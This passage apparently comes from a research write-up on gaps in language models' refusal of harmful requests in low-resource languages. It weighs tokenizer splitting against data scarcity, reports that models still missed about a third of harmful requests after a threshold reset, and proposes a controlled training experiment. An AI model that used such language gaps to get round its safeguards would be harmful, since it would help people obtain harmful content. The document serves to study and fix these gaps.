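Both remedies tested on rare scripts worked for most of those scripts. Resetting the threshold teaches the model nothing new about the language, so where the reset corrected how the model handled a request, the model had already extracted enough information from the token fragments to tell obvious harm from ordinary instructions.

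Successful training is weaker evidence against a smaller tokenizer effect, because extra examples could make up for bad splits as well as scarce data. Sarvam-M's chat answers in Odia improved with extra examples and no new tokenizer.

The remaining failures could also have either cause. After the threshold reset, the models still did not refuse about a third of harmful requests in the six languages. In some of these cases, the model may never have combined the tokens into the word that made the request dangerous, and a stronger refusal signal cannot fix that. But failures also remained in Swahili and Yoruba, and in Bashkir and Tajik in Ivanova's experiment, so incomplete recovery alone does not indicate heavy splitting.

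Comparing how quickly languages recover would be more informative. Researchers could train a model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 refusals in each of several languages that have similar amounts of text but different token counts. If the heavily split languages consistently needed more examples to reach the same refusal rate, splitting would be making refusal harder to learn, even if every language eventually reached that rate.
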